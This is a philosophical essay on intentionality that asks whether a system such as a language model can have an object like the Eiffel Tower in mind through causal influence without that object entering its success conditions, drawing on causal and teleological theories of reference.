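# Whether a system can have an object in mind without targeting it

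## What is being claimed when a system is said to have something in mind

The thought that the sun will set at eight tonight is about the sun, whereas a sunburn is only caused by it. A state or sentence that is directed toward something has what philosophers call aboutness, or intentionality. Names, maps and fuel gauges have it too. People now also ascribe it to machines, as when somebody claims that a language model "had the Eiffel Tower in mind" when it produced a sentence about Paris.

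Such a claim could mean that the tower affected the model through the guidebooks and articles people wrote about it, that something inside the model has the same arrangement as the streets around the tower, or that the model was doing something that could go right or wrong depending on facts about the tower. Any of these can be true without the others, and much of the argument over what machines represent arises because writers show one and then assert another.

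### Aboutness and purpose

Modern discussion of the subject starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano observed that to judge is to affirm or deny something, and that to love or desire is to love or desire something. He took this to be the mark of the mental, claiming that every mental phenomenon has an object in this way and that no physical phenomenon does. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats these as two theses and finds the second weaker on its face, since words, parts of maps and fuel gauges are plainly about things but are not states of mind. He thinks the best repair is to distinguish original from derived aboutness. A map is about the streets of a town because people drew it and read it that way, whereas a walker's belief about those streets does not seem to get its aboutness from anything else. The distinction matters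 for any machine that produces text, because its sentences might get their aboutness from human writers and readers while no state of the machine had any of its own.

Brentano also noticed that a thinker must exist but the object of thought need not, whereas a cause and its effect must both exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes the passage. People can admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, even though he doesn't exist. So aboutness cannot simply be causation traced backwards from effect to cause.

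The technical term "intentionality" is easily confused with intention in the sense of purpose. It comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. But an intention to mend a fence is only one of the states that are about the fence. The belief that it is rotten and the regret at having bought it are also about it. As Speaks puts it, intentions are no more essential to intentionality than beliefs are. Intent is the narrower notion of acting in order to bring about an outcome, as an end or as a means. A system could therefore have states about a thing without intending anything concerning it.

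### Influence, mirroring and targeting

An object has causal influence on a system when it is among the causes of the system's state, either directly or through a chain such as testimony or text. Many things influence a system in this sense, so influence does not pick out a single object. In *About Aboutness* (2019), Tallis follows the light that bounces off a cup, enters the eye and sets off activity in the visual cortex. He asks why the resulting experience is about the cup and not about the retina, which is a more recent cause, or about something further back than the cup's surface, when all of these are links in the same causal chain.

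A structural correspondence is a mapping *f* from internal states to outside things under which, whenever states *a* and *b* stand in some internal relation *R*, the things *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) stand in a matching outside relation *S*. *R* and *S* may be quite different relations. On a thermometer, for example, higher marks correspond to hotter air. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, stresses that such a mapping proves little by itself, because correspondences are everywhere. Three coins ordered by weight mirror three sisters ordered by age, but nobody concludes that the coins are about the sisters.

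Mirroring has a further weakness when the question concerns one particular object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out that a picture of Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like Gandhi, while a thought about Gandhi is not about his doubles. Influence can distinguish between lookalikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph is of Judy, not Trudy, apparently because Judy played a part "in the right way" in its making. Much of the later literature tries to say what the right way is.

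Targeting is the third notion. A system targets an object when the object is part of the success conditions of one of its states or processes, so that the state or process can go right or wrong about it. Success conditions are whatever must be the case for a state, act or output to do its job. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both expand in the heat, and with enough care one could read the temperature off either, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. The function of a state or mechanism is what it is for. On most accounts, that is the effect for which selection, learning or a designer put it there, though the accounts disagree about the details. The thermometer has no intentions, but targeting requires only a standard of success, not a purpose of the system's own.

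### Misrepresentation

A state misrepresents when it presents things as being some way they are not. Mere effects never do this. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, and measles spots mean measles, only in the sense that the first does not occur without the second. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it leaves no room for falsity: the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be false, but if her spots are measles spots, they cannot be false. Similarly, a burn from a tanning lamp may look exactly like a sunburn, but it is an effect of the lamp and not a mistaken sunburn.

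A case that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrates the trouble this makes for purely causal theories. Suppose that some internal state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and that, on a simple causal theory, the state means whatever causes it. One evening, a fox in poor light causes the same state. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But foxes are now among the causes of the state, so by the theory's own rule it means "dog or fox", and the judgement was correct. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, because whatever caused the error becomes part of what the state means. A theory with this problem, known as the disjunction problem, cannot distinguish a mistake from a correct judgement about a wider category.

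Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat the capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) adds that a representation must be able to occur in the absence of the thing it represents, and so must be able to occur wrongly. The usual way to explain such error appeals to function. If a state's function is to detect dogs, then it is in error when a fox triggers it, however often that happens. No version of this explanation is generally accepted, and neither is any rival.

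Anyone judging such a claim about a machine can therefore ask what it would mean for the system to be wrong about the object. If nobody can answer, the evidence so far may show only that the object influences the system. But the question does not settle everything, because a name on its own is neither true nor false. Someone who thinks causal contact is enough for having an object in mind can say that contact fixes *which* object the thought is about, and that error becomes possible only when the thinker judges something about it.

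### The cell in dispute

Influence and targeting vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The object influences the state | The object does not influence the state |
|---|---|---|
| **The object enters the success conditions** | The fuel in a tank and the gauge: the fuel moves the needle, and the reading is right or wrong about the fuel | A first great-grandchild and a will written before the birth: the child cannot have affected the will, which fails if the child does not get the house |
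| **The object does not enter them** | The sun and a sunburn | The Eiffel Tower and a sock in a drawer in another country |

The sock comes from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which uses one of Alan Turing's socks as an example of something that isn't about anything.

The title question asks whether a system in the lower left cell can have an object in mind, given that the object has influenced the system but plays no part in whether anything it does succeeds. The sunburn shows that some occupants of this cell have nothing in mind, but it does not show that this is true of all of them. Mirroring mostly raises the same question, because when an internal structure closely matches an outside one and not by luck, a causal history usually explains the match. However, influence and mirroring might together achieve what neither does alone.

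To have an object in mind, in the disputed sense, is roughly to have a thought, or to use words, about that particular object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it is about Jospin even if she has never seen him. The causal tradition explains this connection by the history that links a thinker or a word to an object. Jessica Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) traces that tradition to the work of Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke. Theories of function also appeal to what Ava's state is for. Pepp applies the phrase to machines too. On Millière and Buckner's account of her view, there may be a primitive, prelinguistic ability to "think of" or "have in mind" a particular object, and language models might achieve it by processing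 their inputs and the text they generate.

In ordinary cases, targeting an object and having it in mind seem to be separable. The writer of the will targets the first great-grandchild, but most people would hesitate to say that he had that very child in mind decades before the birth, which suggests that targeting is not enough. In another case, an old friend comes to mind while a woman is washing dishes, and the thought does not affect how well she washes them. She surely has the friend in mind, so it seems that an object can be in mind with no success at stake. A defender of targeting will reply that the thought has its own success conditions: if she thinks that her friend still lives in Leeds, she is right or wrong about the friend, whatever happens to the dishes. This is a good reply, but if success conditions can belong to the state rather than the task, showing that an object is irrelevant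 to a system's task no longer shows that the system does not target it.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. It operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pre-training, engineers set the network to predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text. At each position *i* it computes

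P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁),

the probability of each possible token given those before it, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token which actually came next would have received a higher probability. This objective rewards a match with the text, including text that is false. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material: first on examples of suitable responses to prompts, then on feedback, typically human rankings of the model's own responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A text-bound model is one whose inputs, outputs and training data are text only. Many current systems also take in images or operate software tools, but the text-bound case is the hardest one for anybody who thinks that models represent the world.

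While the network processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Williams describes the standard way of picturing this, in which the activation vector of a layer with *n* units is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. Researchers look for structural correspondence in the distances and directions within this space.

Researchers read an activation vector with a probe, a small separate classifier. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers collect activation vectors for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b* from the vector *h* and classifies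 the subject as plural when the sum exceeds zero. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vector carries information about number, though the model may not use it.

Interventions test whether a model uses the information in its activation vector. Researchers alter the vector partway through the computation and see how the output changes. If they erase only the information about grammatical number and the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on that information. Researchers can also start from an error, such as a model giving a plural verb to a singular subject while a probe classifies the vector as "plural". If pushing the vector toward "singular" corrects the verb, Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. They add that a theory must supply the standard by which the state was incorrect, because probes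 and interventions do not. Without such a theory, a representation looks just like any other link in a causal chain.

That condition affects the order of inquiry. Theories of function have to come up early, directly after influence, because the experiments on models presuppose some answer to what a state is for. For the claim that a model had the Eiffel Tower in mind, the checks then run as follows:

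- Causal influence: is the tower among the causes of the model's state, and through what chain?
- Structural correspondence: do relations among the model's states mirror relations between the tower and other things?
- Internal use: does later processing depend on those states and relations?
- Success conditions: can the state, or the task it serves, go right or wrong about the tower?
- Reference of words: do the words "Eiffel Tower" in the output refer to the tower?
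- Intent: if the output had some effect on the tower, did the system act in order to bring that effect about?

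## Tracing an object's influence and deciding whether it is enough

The check for causal influence is easy to pass when the object is a famous landmark. Almost everything written about the Eiffel Tower traces back to somebody who saw it, so the tower is among the causes of nearly any state that those writings helped to produce. The dispute is over what such a causal chain shows. One tradition in the philosophy of language holds that a chain of the right sort is enough to have an object in mind. Its best evidence is that people can think and talk about things they know very little about or are mostly wrong about.

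### Reaching an object without describing it

Keith Donnellan's "Reference and Definite Descriptions" (1966) describes a party guest who sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass has water in it, so the description may fit nobody in the room, but the guest has still asked about the man with the glass, and anybody who knows him can answer. Donnellan called this a referential use of a description. In an attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. For example, the chairman of a teetotallers' union might ask the same question after hearing that somebody at the annual party has a martini. If the rumour is false, he has not asked about anyone. The guest's question, unlike the chairman's, came from seeing a particular man.

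Names work in a similar way, although many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. In Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), a speaker has picked up the name of the physicist Richard Feynman but can say only that he was "a physicist". That fits thousands of people, but the speaker still refers to Feynman. Another speaker thinks of Columbus as the first man to realise that the earth is round. Her belief is false but still about Columbus, even though the description fits some forgotten Greek. Donnellan gives the example of a child whose parents introduce a man to him as Tom. The child later remembers only that Tom was at one of his parents' parties. That is true of many men, but the child can still say something about Tom in particular.

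Donnellan's own account of names was historical. An observer who had seen the whole history could find out whom the child is talking about by tracing his remark back to the man whose presence at the party gave rise to it. Kripke instead described a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, and the name passes from one speaker to the next. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the person the parents named, even if she has forgotten where she heard the name. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person that the speaker she got it from used it for.

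Donnellan looks at the speaker's state of mind, while Kripke looks at earlier uses of the word. Bianchi (2026), in *Towards a Thoroughly Kripkean Theory of Proper Name Reference*, considers the two pictures irreconcilable and prefers Kripke's. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, reads Kripke's chain in Donnellan's way. On her reading, one speaker has Feynman in mind and uses his name, which causes a second speaker to have him in mind, and the second speaker's use refers to him because she is thinking of him. Pepp doubts that copying the word could be enough by itself to make the second use refer to him. Suppose that somebody speaks by playing back snippets of other people's recorded speech, and that her only recording of "Bianchi" comes from a conversation about the bicycle company. If she plays it to say something about the philosopher, she refers to the philosopher,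 whatever the history of the snippet. So even those who favour causal contact disagree about which causal history counts, and Pepp holds that it has to run through a thought.

In David Kaplan's case of the swapped picture, retold in Tamburini's *Proximal intentions intentionalism* (2024), a speaker's word refers to something other than what he is thinking of. A portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung behind Kaplan's chair. Without turning round, he points at the place and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." But somebody has replaced it with a portrait of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan concluded that he had said something false about Agnew's picture. A common response is that he intended to refer both to the Carnap portrait and to the picture behind him, and that the second intention took precedence. Tamburini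 objects that nobody has given a principled reason why it should.

Whatever the word "that" picked out, Kaplan plainly did not have Agnew's portrait in mind, since he did not know it was there. He had Carnap's portrait in mind, because it had caused the memory from which he spoke, although the truth of his sentence did not depend on it. This gives some support to the causal side. But it is not a case of having an object in mind without any success conditions, because Kaplan was trying to say something about Carnap's portrait and failed.

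### Two views of how thoughts get their objects

Pepp's *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* uses such cases to contrast two general views. On the Determination View, a person thinks of an object by invoking a property that only that object has. On the Process View, she thinks of it because it was suitably involved in producing her thought. The Process View is modeled on vision. Suppose a woman on a hillside sees a rock, takes it for a man, and remarks on how still he is standing. On the Process View, she has referred to the rock, even if there is also a man in her field of view, as long as her perception of him did not lead her to speak.

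The view is compatible with thought always involving description. Seeing something involves forming an image on the retina. That image is a step in a process that the object started, and it does not determine what one sees by matching one object perfectly. Similarly, a thinker may always ascribe some property to the thing she is thinking of, but the ascription may be quite wrong, because it does not determine which thing that is.

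Defenders of the Determination View can reply to the cases of ignorance that the thinker still has a condition that picks out the right man. The child who remembers Tom could use a condition such as "whoever this memory comes from", and the speaker who mentions Feynman could use one such as "whoever people call by this name". Whether small children have beliefs of this kind, even implicitly, is a long-standing, unresolved dispute. Pepp's *Towards a Sensible Bifurcationism* avoids this dispute with a case in which the thinker rejects every such condition. A woman sees a black cat but is convinced that she is hallucinating. She does not believe that anything is the cat in front of her, or that a cat is causing her experience. Yet she seems to be thinking of the cat she sees, and to believe that it is black and fuzzy and, wrongly, that it does not exist. An opponent could insist that her disbelief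 prevents her from thinking of the cat, but it is hard to see why it would.

The cat example also shows what a causal theorist has to prove. The woman's belief that the cat is black is true or false depending on the cat, so the cat enters the belief's success conditions. Pepp frames the issue as one of explanatory order. She asks for a property of an object that explains why somebody is thinking of it, rather than one the object has because somebody is thinking of it. If causal involvement is that property, the cat enters the success conditions because the woman is thinking of it, and targeting is a consequence of having in mind. If targeting has to come first, causal influence is not enough for having an object in mind. A causal theorist therefore has to say what the causal involvement is without assuming that the object already enters the state's success conditions. She does not have to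 find a thought about an object that cannot be right or wrong about it.

She cannot do this just by refuting the Determination View. A theory on which mental states have selected functions also doesn't require thinkers to have an identifying description, but it does require more than causal contact.

### Causes that never come to mind

Most causes of a thought are not what the thought is about. Pepp gives three examples in *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations*. When I see you, your great-grandmother is among the causes of what I see. When I look at an old photograph of a tree, the technician who developed it is also among the causes. And if my optic nerve has been cut, a tree in front of me still forms an image on my retina. Information about the object travels along each of these chains, but none of them puts the object in mind. Seeing a photograph of a stranger, however, seems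 to bring that stranger to mind, much as seeing her across a railway platform would. Pepp treats this difference as the default position, which anyone who denies it must explain away, but allows that the final word may have to wait for a correct theory of intentionality.

Kaplan proposed in 1969 that a believer must have some causal rapport with the thing she has beliefs about. McKinsey (2009), in *Thought by Description*, complains that no one had clearly stated in the decades since what this relation is. He also gives examples of thoughts whose objects did nothing to cause them. A couple can hope that a house will please them while the architect is still drawing the plans. In an example from Simon Blackburn, a man treasures a handkerchief with his mistress's lipstick on it, and his wife secretly replaces it with a clean one. When he gasps, she says that he expected it to have lipstick on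 it. She seems to be right, even though the new handkerchief had no influence on his expectation.

These examples show at most that causal contact is not necessary for having a thing in mind. They leave open whether it is sufficient, and McKinsey grants that causation helps to fix the object when the thinker perceives it. He also holds that fitting a description is not enough. Robert Sleigh pointed out in 1967 that anybody who knows that there are spies, and that one of them must be the oldest, can deduce that the oldest spy is a spy without gaining knowledge about any particular person. McKinsey therefore requires a mental act of reference based on the assumption that exactly one thing fits the description. The astronomer Le Verrier performed such an act if he used the name "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. So the description theorist also needs a further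 condition, and "mental act of reference" is not obviously clearer than "suitable involvement".

### Evans and the steel balls

Gareth Evans gave the most searching argument that an object's influence on a thought is not enough to make the thought about that object. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he attacked what he called the photograph model, on which a mental state is about whatever it derives from, as a photograph is of whatever stood before the lens. He defended a principle he found in Bertrand Russell, that nobody can make a judgement about an object without knowing which object it is. This requires discriminating knowledge, the ability to tell the object apart from all other things. A thinker could have it by perceiving the object now, being able to recognise it, or knowing something true of it alone.

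Evans's example is a pair of indistinguishable steel balls. Someone who watches both circling the same point believes the same things about each, and it is hard to imagine what it would be for her to think about just one of them. A causal theorist can accept this, because both balls have affected her in the same way. But the causal theorist and Evans disagree about cases where the balls are seen one at a time. Suppose a man sees the first ball on Monday and the second on Tuesday, then loses all memory of Monday. Years later he recalls "that shiny ball" with no idea where or when he saw it. His memory comes from the second ball alone, so on the photograph model he is thinking of the second ball. On Evans's principle he is not, because nothing he can do or say would distinguish it from the first. He could still think of it as "the ball that this memory comes from", but he would be identifying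 it by a description.

The obvious reply is that the man's inability to find out which ball he is thinking of is no reason to deny that he is thinking of one. Pepp distinguishes being able to identify the object from there being a fact about which object it is. She accepts that names refer because speakers think of their bearers, and rejects only the requirement that the thinker be able to single the bearer out. Kripke's example seems to confirm this, since his speaker refers to Feynman but could not pick him out from other physicists. Evans could answer that the man who repeats Feynman's name in the market says something about Feynman without having a thought about him. If so, the market conversation is poor evidence of what any speaker has in mind.

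Suppose the man with the memory adds that the ball had a scratch on it. If his thought concerns the second ball, he is right if and only if that ball had a scratch, whatever the first ball was like. This is coherent, and there are many truths we cannot check. Evans's requirement seems too strong if it rules the thought out merely because the man could never verify it. But the requirement also supplies a standard that involves a particular ball, because an ability to recognise that ball can fail, as it would if the man picked up the wrong one. Evans in effect requires targeting before he will grant that anything is in mind, whereas the causal theorist has to find a substitute in the history of the memory.

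### Madagascar and the dominant source

Evans's earlier paper, "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), raised a problem for Kripke's chain in particular. "Madagascar" was once a corrupt form of a name for part of the African mainland. According to the historical account that Evans quotes, Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied the name to the island, and later speakers followed him. Every one of them may have intended to use the name as the person before had used it. If a name always kept the reference it had at the start of the chain, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland, but it now refers to the island.

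Evans's remedy was itself largely causal. A speaker usually associates a body of information with a name she uses, some of it true and some false. Information can come from a thing without being true of it, as when a man's odd clothes start a false rumour that he is rich. Evans proposed that the speaker intends to refer to the dominant source of this body of information. Nearly everything that people associate with "Madagascar", from the coastline to the lemurs, comes from the island, and only the word itself comes from the mainland.

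One could try to write the proposal as a score. For each candidate object *o*, add up the weights *w* of all the items that come from it:

score(*o*) = Σ *wᵢ*, taken over the items *i* whose source is *o*.

The speaker has in mind the object with the highest score. If every item has the same weight, the rule only counts causal origins and ignores what the speaker is trying to do. Evans did not think that counting would work. He held that a few items of information spread over a person's whole life can outweigh many details from one short period. He also gave weight to the believer's reasons for being interested in the thing. This is awkward for anyone who wants causation alone to determine which object the speaker has in mind, because an interest in a thing is already directed at it. If the weights depend on the believer's interests, the rule presupposes some of the aboutness it was meant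 to explain.

Michael Devitt handles such cases without weighing interests. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, he describes a name as being tied to its bearer each time somebody uses it while perceiving the bearer, and he calls each tie a grounding. One mistaken grounding does not change the name's reference, but a pattern of them does. As more sailors used "Madagascar" in front of the island, the name's reference became indeterminate for a time and then settled on the island. Devitt also drops Kripke's requirement that each speaker intend to preserve the reference, and regards the borrowing of a name as a largely unconscious process for psycholinguists to investigate. The Madagascar case suggests that he loses little by dropping the requirement, since speakers' intentions to preserve the reference did not preserve it. So the case refutes the simple rule that a name belongs to whatever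 stood at the origin of its chain, but it does not rule out more complicated causal theories.

### One thought and many causes

Tallis's question about the cup arises for every theory of this type, since many links contribute to a thought that is about only one of them. Wulfemeyer (2021), in *Cognitive Focus*, calls this the conjunction problem. Suppose that a woman looks at a photograph of an oak on her phone and thinks, "That oak is dying." The chain runs roughly like this:

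1. The sun lights the oak.
2. The oak's bark and few remaining leaves reflect some of the light.
3. A camera lens bends the light onto a sensor.
4. Software turns the sensor's signals into a file.
5. A server stores the file and a network carries a copy to the phone.
6. The phone's screen gives off light in a pattern like that of the original scene.
7. The light forms images on the woman's retinas.
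8. Her optic nerves and visual cortex respond, and she has the thought.

Others contributed less directly, such as the photographer and whoever planted the tree. Without any one of these, the woman would not have had this thought on this occasion, yet she is thinking about the oak.

Simple rules choose the wrong link. The earliest cause would be the sun or something older, and the latest would be an event in her own brain. A subtler suggestion is that a thought is about whatever it carries the most information about, but information theory excludes this quite generally. If *X* affects *Z* only by way of *Y*, then

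I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*Y*; *Z*),

where I(*X*; *Z*) is the amount of information that *Z* carries about *X*. The oak affects her only by way of the screen, so her state cannot carry more information about the oak than about the screen. This rule can never favour the more distant object.

With the same light falling on her retinas, the woman could also have thought that the screen was too bright or that the photographer should have stood further back. Nothing in the causal chain up to her eyes determines whether she is thinking about the oak or the screen. That must depend partly on what happens afterwards.

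The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, which have the same effects. Even knowing the whole causal story would therefore not tell us which of them a speaker means by "rabbit". *Reference, Semantic Reference, and Determination* acknowledges this as a serious challenge to the Process View. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which is meant. Others have concluded that a thinker needs concepts fine enough to distinguish the rabbit from its parts, which leads back towards the Determination View.

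### The reply from focus

Wulfemeyer answers the conjunction problem with a notion of cognitive focus that has three features taken from visual focus and technological aids to it. The object must affect the thinker (causation), its effects must grow stronger (amplification), and the effects of other things must grow weaker (suppression).

An ordinary lens shows that a purely physical process can pick out one stage of a path in roughly this way. For a thin lens of focal length *f* with a sensor at distance *v* behind it, the distance *u* at which things come out sharp satisfies

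1/*f* = 1/*u* + 1/*v*.

With a focal length of 50 millimetres and the sensor 51 millimetres behind the lens, the distance in focus, *u*, is 2,550 millimetres, or about two and a half metres. Light from objects at other distances also reaches the sensor, but blurred. The same things are sharp even if the photographer wanted something else in focus. The analogy is limited because the lens selects a distance rather than an object, so focusing it doesn't separate a tree from its bark.

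*The particularity of photographic experience* makes a more specific proposal for photographs. It argues that when we see something face to face, our visual state is about the particular thing whose surface produced the optical information that vision uses to work out what the thing is like. For a conventional photograph, that thing is the object that was in front of the camera. This account selects the oak rather than the sun or the screen, provided that we can say which information the visual system uses, and for what.

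A causal theorist might combine these ideas by asking what would change the woman's verdict. If the oak had been in full leaf when the photographer came by, she would not have thought it was dying. If the screen had been a third dimmer, she would still have thought so, because vision compensates for differences in brightness. When she is thinking about the screen, a dimmer screen would change her mind about whether it is too bright, but a healthier oak would not. On this proposal, she has in mind the object whose differences would change her verdict, while ordinary differences elsewhere in the chain would not. The proposal avoids the trouble about information because it depends on the verdict's stability rather than the quantity of information. It also allows the same light to produce a thought about the oak or a thought about the screen.

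### Whether targeting returns

A critic will first object to the word "ordinary". Smashing the screen would change the woman's verdict, and so would a filter that turned the leaves brown. To exclude such cases, we have to say when the phone and the eyes are working as they should, which sounds like an appeal to function. The causal theorist could instead count whatever usually happens as ordinary, but then thoughts about oaks would apparently become thoughts about image files if most people began to retouch their photographs of trees.

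She has a better reply, which is to separate the object of the thought from what the thinker ascribes to it. A retouched photograph of Judy is still a photograph of Judy. If the filter fools the woman, she has a false belief about the oak in the original picture, and the picture's history determines which oak that is. The disjunction problem is worst for thoughts about kinds, such as dogs. It is milder for thoughts about one particular thing, because that thing can remain the object of the thought however badly the thinker describes it. The question of depth remains, because something has to make the woman's belief a false one about the oak rather than a true one about the colours in the file.

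The word "verdict" is harder to do without. Noise-cancelling headphones involve causation, amplification and suppression when they reduce the drone of an aircraft engine and let a voice come through, but nobody thinks they have the speaker in mind. The woman's case differs because the signal leads to a judgement that something is dying, and judgements are right or wrong. If the description of focus has to mention judgement, it reintroduces success conditions.

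A defender of focus can agree about the headphones and deny that they matter. Focus was meant to explain which object a thought is about, not what makes a state a thought. Theories of vision separate these questions too. We can find out which of several objects a person saw by tracing the light, without first explaining why there is such a thing as seeing. Similarly, it is a general fact about her that she makes judgements, and that fact doesn't involve the oak. Given that fact, causal facts alone might determine that her belief is about the oak, and whether the belief is correct would then depend on the oak. The explanation would not assume that she already targets the oak.

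The critic's best answer is that selecting an object and answering to it are a single achievement. On this view, the oak is the right link to choose because the woman's ways of forming and correcting her belief are suited to getting the oak right. To check her belief, she would zoom in on the branches or visit the tree in spring. Dickie, in *Cognitive focus*, uses the same phrase as Wulfemeyer for a theory of this sort, which she offers as an alternative to both causal and descriptive accounts. She starts from the fact that justification tends to lead to truth, and argues that what a thought is about is fixed by a relation that secures focus on an object in that sense. A causal theorist and an opponent of causal theories can both adopt the phrase, which suggests that the metaphor can't be used to decide between their theories.

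Devitt's exchange with Pepp concerns the same gap. In her paper for a volume on *Naming and Necessity*, Pepp explains referential uses by saying that they have an independent target. A use has such a target when the speaker calls attention to something that she has picked out in some way other than by its bearing the name, for instance by looking at it. This notion of a target is narrower than that of an object's entering success conditions, and different from it. Devitt asks what makes a speaker target one thing and not another, and complains that Pepp relies on intuitions about phrases that need explaining as much as Donnellan's "having in mind" did. On his own causal account, the target is whatever is, or was, the focus of the perception that led to the use of the word.

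Devitt then argues that a target of this kind does not determine what a name refers to. A cynical journalist watches General Westmoreland at his desk during the Vietnam War and says, "Napoleon is inventing his body count." The journalist is thinking of Westmoreland, but the joke works only if "Napoleon" still refers to the French emperor, so on Devitt's account the remark has two causal histories. This is a strong objection to Pepp's account of names, but not to the claim that causal contact puts an object in mind, since Devitt relies on that claim to explain how the journalist came to be thinking of Westmoreland.

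Devitt and Pepp are closer on what having in mind consists in than their dispute suggests. Devitt is right to ask for an explanation of targeting, but "the focus of the perception" needs explaining too. The journalist's perception of Westmoreland also had many causes, and we still need to know why its focus was the general and not the light from the window. Devitt should probably leave this to the psychology of perception, as he leaves the borrowing of names to psycholinguistics. Pepp accepts that examples are not enough. Without a positive account of what connects the woman to the cat she believes she is hallucinating, we can't tell which other cases have the same connection.

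If the defender's division of labour is sound, causal contact can be enough for a person to have an object in mind, because nobody doubts that people have thoughts and the only open question is which object a given thought is about. This reasoning does not extend to a system that may not have thoughts at all. Tracing the tower's influence on a language model, through any number of guidebooks, would at most show which object one of the model's states is about, if it is about anything.

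## Working out whether an object enters the success conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates why a state represents anything at all from why it represents what it does. Philosophers who explain aboutness through success hope to answer both questions by saying what a state is for. They disagree about whose success counts, and the answer affects which objects a state can be right or wrong about.

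### What a causal explanation leaves out

Suppose a hare sees a fox and runs. A complete causal explanation would trace the effects of the light from the hare's eye through its brain to its legs. As de Souza Filho points out in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, this explanation would still hold if everything around the animal were different except the stimulus. A painted board that sent the same light into the eye would produce the same run. To explain whether the hare escaped from anything, we also need to know what result it was pursuing and the condition under which running achieves that result, which is that a predator is nearby. De Souza Filho thinks scientists are justified in calling a state a representation when doing so explains successes and failures of this kind.

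An opponent could extend the causal story to include the fox, the chase and the hare's survival. That would explain why the hare is alive, but not why its survival counts as the success of the run while its loss of energy does not. Theories of function are meant to supply a standard of success. Most of them are etiological, which means that they explain a thing's function by its history, usually of selection or learning. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because ancestral glands helped their owners by secreting it. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, so we can say that it malfunctions.

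The history has to be of the right kind. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample that Wright came to accept. A man grips a pole, and his grip conducts an electric current that stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity is not its function. Wright responded by requiring the effect to be beneficial, while others required a process of selection.

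### Beliefs, desires and a suspected circle

Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that we can explain the truth of beliefs by the success of actions, and J. T. Whyte developed the idea in the 1990s as success semantics. Its central claim is that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it causes, together with the believer's desires, would fulfil those desires.

This helps with the case of the woman who thinks of an old friend while washing dishes. If she wanted to visit her friend, she would go to Leeds because she believes the friend still lives there, and the trip would succeed only if that belief were true. So the belief's success conditions depend on what it would lead her to do in other circumstances, not on what she is doing now.

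The trip also depends on her beliefs about trains and addresses, so one true belief does not guarantee success. David Papineau proposes applying the formula to whole sets of beliefs first, and then comparing sets that have a member in common to find out what that member contributes. But even if all her beliefs are true, the train may break down. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, therefore adopts Bence Nanay's weaker requirement that a true belief make success more probable. For a belief that *p*, this is roughly

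P(success | *p*) > P(success | not-*p*).

The inequality alone would not identify *p*, since many conditions, such as good weather, improve the odds of a successful trip.

A more basic complaint is that the account is circular. It explains what a belief is about by what would fulfil a desire. But if a desire for chocolate is a state that causes people to do whatever would get them chocolate if their beliefs were true, then we need to know what the beliefs are about before we can say what the desire is for. Whyte tried to avoid this by appealing to basic desires, whose objects do not depend on beliefs. Such a desire is for whatever makes it go away while reinforcing the behaviour that brought this about. But a perfect imitation of chocolate would do this as well as the real thing, so the desire would seem to be for chocolate or fake chocolate.

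Shojaeenejad replies that we should start with a desire for the taste, which the imitation does satisfy. Desires for tastes and feelings give content to a first set of beliefs, those beliefs give content to further desires, and so on. This removes the circularity, although it would take many steps to get from a taste to a friend in Leeds. It also makes the account depend on experiences, so a system without any could not acquire content this way.

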